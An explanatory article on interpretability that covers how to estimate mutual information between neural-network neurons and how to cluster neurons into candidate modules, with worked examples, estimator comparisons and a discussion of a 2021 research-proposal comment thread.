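# Finding modules in neural networks by grouping neurons that share information

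## Modules, neurons and shared information

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit the training data. Training does not explain how the resulting network works. Researchers hope that the network contains modules, parts that a person can study and describe one at a time. Nobody marks out these modules in advance, so researchers have to find them. One family of methods uses the network's activity to measure how much information neurons share, then groups the neurons that share a lot and separates those that share little.

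### Neurons, activations and features

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of incoming signals and firing according to how that sum compares with a threshold. Neurons are arranged in layers, and a deep network applies many layers in sequence. For the purpose of finding modules, a neuron (or unit) is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation on an input is the number it gives for that input. A layer's activation is the list of its neurons' activations, so a layer with 500 neurons turns each input photograph into a point in a 500-dimensional space.

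Transformers, the design behind most language models, keep a running vector called the residual stream for each position in the text. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The vector's coordinates count as neurons under the definition above, but the choice of coordinates is somewhat arbitrary because the layers read the vector through weight matrices that can mix the coordinates in any way.

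A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a dog". The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, and some neurons come close. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers inspecting recurrent language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

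Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to audit. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor can reasonably conclude that the model is biased. It is much less clear what to conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. Both examples are Chris Olah's, from *Interpretability* (2021), a call for research proposals that Bergal and Beckstead posted.

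Why would a neuron mix features? The usual model treats the activation vector h as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is its direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has enough dimensions for both and anyone who knew the two directions could recover each feature's value exactly.

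In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three features can lie in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart. Reading along the direction of feature 1 then gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, so the other features interfere. If only feature 1 is on, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both on with value 1, their readings shrink to ½. If all three are on with value 1, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well for sparse features, those that are rarely on. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as two features sharing a single dimension become sparser, a nonlinear decoder of this kind recovers nearly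 all of their variance, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Sparse autoencoders and probes, two other tools for finding features, will serve as comparisons. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry matches one feature, and according to Barez and colleagues, they had extracted features this way from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one chosen property from the activations. If it succeeds, the property can be read from the activations. Shi and colleagues place this near the weak end of the claims one can make about a feature, because the network may not use the property.

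### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

Run a network on many inputs and each neuron's activation becomes a random variable, with some values common and others rare. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the fraction of inputs on which X takes the value x. A neuron that is on for half of the inputs and off for the rest has an entropy of 1 bit, and a neuron that never fires has an entropy of 0. The joint entropy H(X,Y) applies the same formula to pairs of values.

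Mutual information (MI) is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

It is the same in both directions, it is never negative, and it equals zero only if the variables are independent.

Consider two on/off neurons, A and B, with these frequencies:

| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | 40% | 10% | 50% |
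| A off | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Each neuron is on half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The joint entropy, from the four cells in the middle of the table, is about 1.72 bits. The neurons therefore share 2 − 1.72 ≈ 0.28 bits. There is a shortcut to the same figure. Someone who knows A can guess that B matches it, and remains unsure only about whether this is one of the 20% of inputs on which the two differ. The uncertainty about a 20% event, written H(0.2), is 0.72 bits, so A removes 1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits of the uncertainty about B. Two neurons that agree on 80% of inputs sound closely tied, yet one supplies little more than a quarter of what an observer would need to know the other. (Unrelated neurons with these totals would already agree half the time.)

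For more than two variables there is total correlation, the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

With two variables, total correlation is the same as mutual information. If we add a third neuron, C, that always copies A, the separate entropies sum to 3 bits, the joint entropy stays at 1.72 bits because C adds no information, and the total correlation is 1.28 bits. Summing the mutual information of the three pairs gives 1.56 bits instead, because the information B shares with A is counted again when B is paired with C.

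Total correlation also makes precise what it means to cut a network along its weakest informational seam. Split a set of neurons into groups G and K. Rearranging the definitions gives

TC(all) = TC(G) + TC(K) + I(G;K)

The left side does not depend on the split, so the split with the least mutual information between the groups also keeps the most total correlation inside them. Repeating this step within G and within K yields a hierarchy of groups. However, a neuron that never fires shares zero bits with the others, so splitting it off gives a perfect score of zero but reveals nothing about the network's modules.

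The definitions can be applied to different variables, and the choice matters a great deal for polysemantic neurons. Suppose two features switch on and off independently, each on for half of the inputs, so that they share 0 bits. If one neuron carries their sum and another their difference, which is the 45-degree case from above up to scale, each neuron has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has a joint entropy of 2 bits. The neurons therefore share 1 bit even though the features are independent. The neurons' ordinary correlation is zero, so it would not reveal this dependence. A method that groups neurons would put the two together, while a method that groups directions could separate the features.

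All of these quantities depend on the inputs. The same network, with the same weights, has different mutual information values on holiday photographs and on X-rays. Real activations are also continuous and high-dimensional, which makes these quantities hard to estimate from data.

### Two meanings of "module"

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to beauty in art because everyone finds it important but nobody can say exactly what it means. Two of its meanings matter most here, and they are easy to confuse.

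In the informational sense, a module is a part of the network that shares little information with the rest, as measured by the mutual information between groups of neurons. *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* (2020) makes this an explicit objective, which is to divide the neurons of a layer into groups so that the mutual information summed over all pairs of groups is as small as possible.

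In the functional sense, a module is a part that does a separate job. The natural test is ablation, which means removing the part's activity and seeing what the network can no longer do. If removing a group of neurons leaves the network unable to recognize faces but otherwise intact, that is some evidence that the group is a face module. Functional modularity is the harder kind to measure. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* examines how to measure whether a sub-network is independent, and whether different measures agree.

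Much research uses neither test and instead looks at how neurons are connected. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measures modularity by how well a network splits into sets of neurons with strong connections within each set and weak connections between sets. Networks whose training ended with pruning, the removal of some of the weights, often scored as more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with the same sparsity and distribution of weights. This result doesn't show whether the sets carry separate information or do separate jobs.

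A group of neurons can be an informational module without being a functional one, or the reverse. For example, an image classifier might have one group of neurons that detects skis and another that detects snow, with no signal passing between them. The groups do separate jobs, and ablating one leaves the other working. But they still share information, because most photographs of skis also show snow. If the classifier is tested on photographs of ski shops instead, much of that shared information may disappear, even though the network hasn't changed.

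The opposite case could arise in a network that reads a two-digit number and determines whether it is divisible by seven. If one group of neurons represents the tens digit, another represents the units digit, and all numbers from 00 to 99 are equally common, the two groups share 0 bits. Yet the answer depends on both digits, so ablating either group ruins the network's performance. Each group seems to have its own job of reading one digit, but a complete account of each group would still leave out the step that combines the digits, and the mutual information between the groups does not indicate that this step exists.

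Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) face a related difficulty in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They look for functional modules by clustering units that function alike, so they have to decide what makes two units alike. Units can be similar because they respond to inputs in the same way or because they affect the outputs in the same way. Mutual information between activations depends only on how units respond to inputs, so any conclusion about how they affect the outputs needs a further argument or experiment.

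### The proposal to cluster neurons by mutual information

A 2021 online comment thread contains a short and unusually direct statement of the idea. On 29 October 2021, Bergal and Beckstead posted Olah's call for work on reverse engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy. Olah acknowledged that the largest circuit worked out by then had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model. He suggested modularity as one way to deal with this difference in scale, because if a network breaks into components, auditors might need to examine only a few of them. His hypothetical example of a big success was a subgraph responsible for social reasoning that made up 0.1% of the model, where any attempt to mislead people would show up.

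Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (request for proposals), which was online by 5 November 2021. He worried less about scale and thought the bottleneck was that researchers almost never understood even a small piece of a network well. He thought they should aim to understand a piece well enough to replace it without making the network perform worse. He also predicted that a neuron will often make sense only in the context of other neurons, which is one reason to care about groups.

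In the thread below the post, a commenter suggested training a model to predict the activations of one set of neurons from those of another. The prediction loss would be used to estimate statistical quantities such as mutual information. The commenter also suggested generating inputs that produce the same activations in a chosen set of neurons, to illustrate what the set does. The commenter had not run an experiment, but tentatively offered to run one if nobody else did.

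Another participant asked how the result would be used. Suppose that half of layer 7 explains 40% of the variance in the other half, rising towards perhaps 55% as the predicting model grows. The participant asked what follows from that degree of predictability, and what use the predictor itself is. Generating inputs that produce the same activations in part of the model seemed more informative, but also close to existing feature visualisation, which produces inputs that strongly activate a neuron. The participant would mostly welcome such techniques within a focused project to understand what models are thinking, and was unsure what to make of them in isolation.

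The reply's central claim is that if two halves of a network have little mutual information, a person can understand one without first understanding the other. The commenter therefore suspected that interpreting a model should follow a hierarchical clustering of its neurons by mutual information, with large groups that split into smaller ones. Because mutual information is differentiable, training could also push a network towards modularity and make the clustering work better. The commenter agreed that the new technique resembles feature visualisation but preferred it because it stays within the normal range of inputs and does not seem to assume that the model computes a linear function.

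This answers part of the objection. A low figure would be useful because researchers could use it to decide where to divide the network. A middling figure, like the 40% in the example, would not help them decide, and the reply gives no threshold below which researchers can safely study the halves separately. The reply also shifts from the informational sense of "module" to the functional one. If two halves have little mutual information, observing one reveals little about the activity of the other, but it may still be impossible to understand what each half contributes by studying it alone. In the divisibility network, the two halves share no information and still make sense only together. How often trained networks behave like this is an empirical question that the thread left open.

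## Estimating how much neurons share

The formula for mutual information (MI) needs the probability of every pair of values that two neurons can take. For a trained network, these probabilities are unknown, so researchers estimate MI from a sample of N inputs and the two neurons' activations on each. The simplest method uses observed frequencies in place of the probabilities. Because MI is not a linear function of the probabilities, this estimate is wrong on average even though the frequencies are right on average. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that this bias is usually a more serious problem than random scatter. Computing time also matters, because a layer of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs.

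### Binning

The simplest estimator divides each neuron's range into K bins, counts how many inputs fall into each of the K × K cells, and applies the discrete formula to the resulting table. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this for image classifiers, using 60,000 random activation samples. Each bin held 5% of a neuron's values, and they added a bin for values at or just above zero, where many activations lie.

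Suppose that two neurons are independent, so that they share 0 bits. In a finite sample, some cells receive slightly more inputs than independence predicts and others slightly fewer. The formula counts both kinds of departure as shared information, so they don't cancel. When the cells are well filled, the average excess is about

bias ≈ (K − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

Here (K − 1)² is the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. With N = 1,000, the bias is 0.06 bits for 10 bins and 0.61 bits for 30 bins. The 30-bin figure is more than twice the 0.28 bits that two on/off neurons share if they agree on 80% of inputs, though it is rough because 30 bins make 900 cells, with only about one input per cell. With the bins and sample size that Li and colleagues used, the formula gives a negligible bias of about 0.005 bits.

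A researcher can subtract the expected bias, but Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger warn in *Estimating Mutual Information* that the first correction term is often not enough. Some correction is important for grouping because the bias differs between pairs. A neuron that is off for most inputs fills only a few bins, and for neurons with K₁ and K₂ occupied bins the formula becomes (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2). Two active neurons therefore seem to share more information than an active neuron and a less active one, even if all of them are independent. As a result, a clustering algorithm could group neurons by how active they are.

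Using fewer bins reduces the bias but hides any dependence within a bin. With two bins per neuron, the estimate for any pair is at most 1 bit. Binning also becomes impractical for larger groups of neurons, since ten neurons with ten bins each have ten billion possible joint patterns. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) describes the same exponential growth in recordings of biological neurons.

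### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and his co-authors replaced bins with distances, and their estimator goes by their initials, KSG. Each input becomes a point whose coordinates x and y are the two activations. For each point, the algorithm finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y. It then counts the other points whose x-value lies within that distance, n_x, and those whose y-value does, n_y. The estimate is

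I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over all points, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The estimate is roughly the average of log(kN / (n_x n_y)). For example, with N = 1,000 and k = 3, a vertical strip and a horizontal strip of 55 points each should cross in a square with 55 × 55 / 1,000 ≈ 3 points if the neurons are independent. That matches k, so the logarithm is close to zero. If the neurons are strongly dependent, points that are close in x are also close in y, and each strip might hold only 10 points. Then kN / (n_x n_y) is 30, and its logarithm is about 4.9 bits.

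Kraskov and colleagues tested the estimator on many distributions and found no systematic error for independent variables, to within a statistical error of about 0.001 nats or less. They conjectured that the estimator is exact in this case but had no proof. The lack of systematic error is useful for finding neurons that share no information. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4 in general, and a much larger k for testing independence. Comparing every pair of points takes time proportional to N², but sorting the points or placing them in a grid is considerably faster.

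KSG assumes that no two points have identical coordinates, but neurons often output identical values. For example, many networks use rectified linear units, which output exactly zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the estimator, explains that duplicates can make the distance to the nearest neighbour zero and cause significant bias. Kraskov and colleagues propose adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to break the ties. Very skewed values also cause problems. On one skewed distribution, KSG failed when they applied it directly but worked very well after they took logarithms, which leave the true MI unchanged.

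The same formula works when x and y are vectors, and one method for splitting activation space uses it to decide which subspaces to merge. But distances become less informative as dimensions are added. Abdelaleem and his co-authors report that traditional estimators, including nearest-neighbour ones, often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total.

### Matrix-based Rényi entropy

*Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* compares whole groups of neurons with a different estimator. It begins with a table of how similar the group's activations are on each pair of inputs. For n inputs, the entry for inputs i and j is

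exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where xᵢ is the vector of the group's activations on input i, and σ sets how far apart two vectors must be to count as different. Dividing the table by the sum of its diagonal gives a matrix A whose eigenvalues λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The entropy of order α is

H_α(A) = (1 / (1 − α)) log₂ Σ λᵢ^α

The second group has its own matrix B. Two inputs are jointly similar only if both groups respond to them similarly, so the joint matrix is the entry-by-entry product of A and B, rescaled. Its entropy is H_α(A,B), and the estimate of MI is H_α(A) + H_α(B) − H_α(A,B), as in the ordinary definition.

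This avoids estimating probabilities and works as easily for a hundred neurons as for one. The memory and time it needs depend mostly on the number of inputs, n, because the matrix has n² entries and finding its eigenvalues takes time roughly proportional to n³.

The weakness of this estimate is its sensitivity to σ. If σ is very large, all inputs look alike, each matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and all the entropies are zero. If σ is very small, every input looks different, and each of the three entropies equals log₂ n. The estimate is then also log₂ n, or about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs, whether or not the groups are related. Between these extremes the estimate is informative, but it is an analogue of MI and depends on σ and α. Scores are therefore comparable only if the researcher sets σ and α in the same way for every group, which is difficult when groups differ in size because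 distances grow with the number of neurons.

### Neural estimators

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a second network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of activations from shuffled ones. A real pair (x, y) comes from the same input. A shuffled pair takes x from one input and y from another, which destroys any dependence. The critic outputs a number T(x,y), and training adjusts it to make the following quantity as large as possible:

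E_real[T(x,y)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(x,y)]

With exact averages, this estimate never exceeds the true MI in nats, and it equals the true MI when the critic is the best possible one. That critic outputs the logarithm of p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)), up to an additive constant. The method accepts groups of any size but requires training a network for every comparison.

In practice the averages come from samples, and a few shuffled pairs with a large T can dominate the second average. The estimate therefore has a high variance and can exceed the true value. A variant called SMILE limits T to a fixed range. Another variant, InfoNCE, trains the critic to pick out the real partner of x from a batch of candidates. Its estimates are steadier but cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

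Critics also overfit. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared exactly 4 bits and gave the critic 256 pairs. The estimate on the training data rose past 4 bits with no visible change there, while the estimate on held-out data rose and then collapsed. They recommend stopping training when the held-out estimate peaks and reporting the training estimate from that point. They also recommend repeating this on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the estimates change in a straight line as the fractions shrink, a researcher can extrapolate to unlimited data. If they don't, the researcher should report that the estimation failed.

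### Predicting some neurons from others

The 2021 thread's proposal, to estimate MI from the loss of a model that predicts one set of neurons, Y, from another, X, relies on the identity

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when X is known. If the model outputs a probability for each possible value of Y, its average loss in bits on new inputs is at least H(Y|X). Subtracting the loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on MI, which rises as the predictor improves.

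H(Y) is easy to calculate for one binned neuron, but for a large group it requires a second model that predicts Y without seeing X, and that model's loss is also too high. The difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) points to significant bias in such estimates, because separately trained models may not be consistent with each other.

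The thread's own example instead used the share of one half-layer's variance that the other half explains, 40% or perhaps 55%. If Y is a single neuron whose activations follow a Gaussian distribution, explaining a fraction R² of its variance implies at least −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits of shared information. That is 0.37 bits for 40% and 0.58 bits for 55%. For a group, the minimum also depends on how its neurons relate to each other. If Y consists of 250 independent Gaussian neurons, each 40% explained, the two halves share at least 92 bits, but if the 250 neurons are copies of one another, the minimum is still 0.37 bits. The percentage of variance explained is therefore not a substitute for MI between groups.

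Poor predictions are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained linear models to predict the units of one image classifier from those of another with the same design. The average squared error was 0.17 in the first layer and 0.48 in the fifth, even when they did not limit how many units the linear models could use. They could not tell whether the later layers had learned different things or whether the linear models were inadequate.

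### When the true value is infinite

All of these methods assume that the MI is finite, but it may be infinite for continuous activations in a network without noise. If a neuron's activation varies continuously and another neuron's exact value determines it, the second neuron's value gives the first to unlimited decimal places, so the MI is infinite. The same is true between a neuron and the group of neurons that feeds it, and it can be true between two groups in the same layer. If a group has many more neurons than there are dimensions along which the inputs vary, its activations will usually identify the input exactly, and the input determines all other activations. Two single neurons in a layer usually share a finite amount of information because each discards most of what the input contains.

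Treating a finite dataset as the whole population doesn't help, because every pair of neurons can get the same score. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and no neuron gives the same value twice. Each neuron's value then identifies the input, so every pair shares log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, whether or not the two neurons belong to the same module.

Earlier studies had binned activations and reported that the MI between the input and a layer fell during training, which they called compression. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) proved that in a noiseless network with smoothly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, the true MI is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, so it could not have fallen. Since the input determines which bin each activation falls into, the binned MI equals the entropy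 of the binned layer, which is high when activations spread over many bins and low when they gather in a few. The earlier studies had therefore measured how tightly a layer clusters its inputs, and the bin width determined which clusters they saw.

They checked this by adding Gaussian noise to each neuron of a small tanh network, which makes the MI finite. The MI between the input and a layer rose while the activations spread out, and it fell when activations for inputs of the same class clustered tightly. When they trained the network with a constraint on its weights that prevented tight clusters, the MI no longer fell. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits, binning whole layers failed because, even with two bins per neuron, almost every one of 10,000 images had its own pattern, so the entropy stayed at its maximum throughout training.

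A binned MI between two neurons can still be useful if it is read as the information they share at a given resolution. Adding noise is another way to set the resolution. A Gaussian neuron with standard deviation 1 and a noisy copy of it share 3.3 bits if the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and 6.6 bits if it has standard deviation 0.01. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) added noise only when calculating information, not when running the network, and they acknowledge that this choice is "inevitably somewhat arbitrary".

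In the digit classifier, Goldfeld and colleagues found about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of 0.05 or 0.1, 86 errors at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. Differences much smaller than 0.1 therefore seem not to affect this network's accuracy, and it would be reasonable to ignore them when measuring what its neurons share. Precision takes many samples, however. For one of their small networks, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion, although they found that 4 million were enough in practice.

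### Mutual information and correlation

Given these difficulties, is MI worth estimating at all? The correlation coefficient ρ is much cheaper and needs no bins, neighbours or critics. For two Gaussian variables it even determines the MI:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

For Gaussian pairs, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits of MI, 0.9 or −0.9 to 1.20 bits, and 0.99 to 2.83 bits. Since MI increases with |ρ|, both measures rank Gaussian pairs in the same order.

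For other distributions, the correlation can be zero even when one variable determines the other. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². The correlation is zero because y is 1 whether x is −1 or 1. But x determines y, so their MI equals all of y's entropy, 0.92 bits. If x varied continuously, the MI would be infinite. Something similar could happen in a network if one neuron responds to a quantity and another responds to how far that quantity is from its usual value. Stretching one neuron's values unevenly, for instance by cubing them, also changes the correlation but not the MI.

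Li and colleagues tested whether the choice matters in practice. They trained four image classifiers with the same AlexNet-based design from different random starting points. For each unit in one network, they looked for the most similar unit in another, first by correlation and then by binned MI. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same under both measures. The researchers described the overall results as qualitatively the same and concluded that correlation was adequate.

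That conclusion is reasonable for finding near-copies. If two units detect almost the same pattern, their activations are nearly proportional, and any sensible measure will score them highly. Grouping neurons within a network also depends on moderate and weak scores, because these determine where one group ends and another begins. Comparing the two measures in the fourth layer, where 92% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, would have been more informative than comparing them among the best matches. The published MI matches cover only the first two layers, where the relationships between units looked simple when plotted. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the two measures would produce the same groups.

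### Large values and many dimensions

Strong dependence is hard to measure precisely. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and y records which of n equal intervals contains it, they share log₂ n bits, but a sample with fewer than n inputs can't include every value of y. Foresti and her colleagues cite a general result that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee from N samples that the MI is more than roughly log N. Establishing 20 bits therefore takes on the order of a million inputs, and establishing the 92 bits in the example of 250 independent neurons would take around 10²⁷.

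KSG has the same problem. According to *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014), nearest-neighbour estimators need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true MI, because researchers have mostly designed estimators to detect independence. Even for Gaussian variables, MI is difficult to estimate when the dependence is very strong. At ρ = 0.999999 the MI is about 9.5 bits. Overstating ρ by one millionth makes the estimate infinite, while understating it by the same amount lowers the estimate by half a bit. This is tolerable for pairs of neurons, since a method that looks for weak links can treat all very strong ones alike, but it is a serious obstacle to measuring what large groups share.

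Foresti and colleagues compared six estimators and found that none was best in every case. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics and needed less computation. In high dimensions, the results depended heavily on how the data was prepared. In one test, each pair was two images of the same class, drawn from ten classes, so the two images shared 3.3 bits. The errors, converted to bits, are listed below. The last entry, MINDE, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data.

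| Estimator | Digit images, 784 pixels | Photographs compressed to 16 numbers | Photographs compressed to 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE | 0.74 | 0.17 | numerically unstable |

The critics failed completely on uncompressed photographs, while compression made the problem almost trivial. But the photographs in each pair shared only their class, which the compressing network evidently preserved. Someone studying an unfamiliar layer doesn't know what information its halves share, so compression might discard that information.

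Another of their tests shows that the shape of each variable's distribution can greatly affect the estimate. Two datasets with 64 dimensions on each side had the same mutual information, 128 nats, but one had Gaussian values and the other had uniform values. The version of MINDE they tested estimated about 100 nats for the first and only 50 for the second. The distribution of activations varies greatly between neurons, so a similar error could make some groups look less connected than they are.

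Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic about cases where the dependence runs through few dimensions. In their 500-dimensional data, 256 samples were enough to measure 4 bits of shared information accurately when the dependence ran through only 10 underlying dimensions. When it ran through 100, the estimate captured only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. When it ran through all 500, none of the critics they tried produced an estimate close to the true value. Two halves of a layer would resemble the first case if they share a handful of strong features, and the other cases if they share hundreds of weak ones. A researcher can get some indication of which case applies by increasing the critic's internal dimensions until the estimate stops rising.

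## Turning pairwise scores into groups of neurons

To find candidate modules, a researcher records the network's activations, fills a table with an MI estimate for each pair of neurons, cleans up the table, runs a clustering algorithm on it and tests the resulting groups. Choices at every step can change the result.

### Building the similarity matrix

The recording has one row per input and one column per neuron. The estimator scores every pair of columns, and the score for neurons i and j becomes entry Aᵢⱼ of the similarity matrix A. Because MI is symmetric, n neurons require n(n − 1)/2 estimates, or about 8.4 million for a layer of 4,096 neurons. At a millisecond per pair, this takes a little over two hours. An estimator that trains a small network for a minute on each pair would need 16 years. By contrast, a single matrix multiplication produces all the correlation coefficients. Excluding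 the residual stream, Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, which form about 105 billion pairs across the whole model.

The diagonal of the matrix holds each neuron's score with itself, which for MI is the neuron's entropy. These scores don't help identify groups, so the researcher sets them to zero.

The remaining scores may need normalising. Two neurons can't share more information than the smaller of their entropies, so raw MI makes rarely active neurons look isolated. For example, a neuron that is on for 1% of inputs has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so it shares only 0.08 bits with an exact copy of itself. The on/off neurons A and B from the earlier table have entropies of 1 bit each and share 0.28 bits. Dividing each score by the larger entropy in the pair gives 1 for the copies and 0.28 for A and B, which sensibly ranks the copies higher.

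Some researchers also set all scores below a threshold to zero, which saves memory and removes some noise. But if an unrelated pair has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a layer of 4,096 unrelated neurons would still have about 84,000 accidental links.

### Three ways of clustering

Suppose that any two of neurons 1, 2 and 3 share 0.5 bits, as do any two of neurons 4, 5 and 6, while any neuron in the first trio shares 0.05 bits with any neuron in the second. The two trios are the obvious groups, so it is easy to see how the algorithms find them.

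Hierarchical clustering begins with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. In average linkage, the similarity of two groups is the average score between their members. Here the algorithm assembles the trios at 0.5 bits and joins them at 0.05 bits. The result is a tree of the kind the 2021 thread proposed. To get a single set of groups, the researcher cuts the tree at a chosen level, which determines how many groups there are. Any cut between 0.05 and 0.5 bits gives the two trios, but the tree for a real layer may have no such gap.

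NeuroX, a toolkit for analysing neurons, clusters this way but uses correlation instead of MI. It defines the distance between two neurons as 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is their correlation, so neurons with strongly opposed activations count as close. By default it cuts the tree at an average distance of 0.5. Correlation is undefined for a neuron whose activation never changes, so the code sets it to zero, which puts the neuron in a group of its own.

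Spectral clustering treats the matrix as a network of links with strengths Aᵢⱼ. It looks for a division that cuts only a small part of each group's total link strength. Checking every division is impossible for a large layer, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. It divides each Aᵢⱼ by √(kᵢkⱼ), where kᵢ is the sum of neuron i's scores with all other neurons. It then subtracts the result from the identity matrix and finds the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each neuron a set of coordinates. Strongly linked neurons get similar coordinates, so a simple method such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, can separate the groups.

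For the six neurons, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.26 and then 1.43 four times. The jump from 0.26 to 1.43 suggests two groups. The first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, while the second is positive for one trio and negative for the other. In practice, researchers often fix the number of groups in advance. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) used 16 groups for small image classifiers and 32 for large ones. Repeating some of the small-classifier experiments with 8 and 12 groups gave similar results. The links between neurons came from the network's weights or from squared rank correlations between activations, not from MI.

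The third approach is to define a score for any division into groups and search for the division with the highest score. The usual choice is the modularity score:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here 2m is the sum of all entries in the matrix, gᵢ is the group of neuron i, and δ is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the pair's expected score under a chance model, given how much each neuron shares in total. Q is the fraction of all similarity that lies within groups, minus the fraction expected under the chance model.

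In the example, each neuron's total is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15 bits, so 2m is 6.9 and the chance model predicts 1.15²/6.9 ≈ 0.19 bits for every pair. Grouping two neurons together raises Q if they share more than this and lowers it if they share less. The six pairs within the trios account for 3 of the 3.45 bits in all 15 pairs, or 87%. The chance model predicts 50%, so Q ≈ 0.37. Putting all six neurons in one group gives Q = 0, because the actual and predicted shares are both 100%. Moving neuron 3 into the other trio gives Q ≈ 0.07, and putting each neuron in its own group gives Q ≈ −0.17.

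Q depends on how the researcher prepares the matrix. If each neuron has an entropy of 2 bits and the researcher forgets to clear the diagonal, putting each of the six neurons in its own group gives a Q of 0.47, while the correct trios give only 0.45. With the diagonal cleared, Q for the trios is 0.37. It rises to 0.50 if a threshold removes the 0.05-bit scores, and falls to 0.15 if the estimator adds 0.2 bits to every pair. The neurons are the same in every case, so values of Q are comparable only if their matrices were built the same way.

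Maximising Q also determines the number of groups, but there are too many possible divisions to check them all. The Louvain algorithm starts with every neuron in its own group and moves each one in turn to the neighbouring group where it raises Q the most. In the example, joining neurons 1 and 2 raises Q by 0.09, while joining neurons 1 and 4 would lower it by 0.04. When no move raises Q, the algorithm repeats the process with each group as a single node. Louvain can produce a group whose parts have no links to each other, because a neuron that connected them may later move away. The Leiden algorithm refines the groups before merging them, which guarantees that every group is connected.

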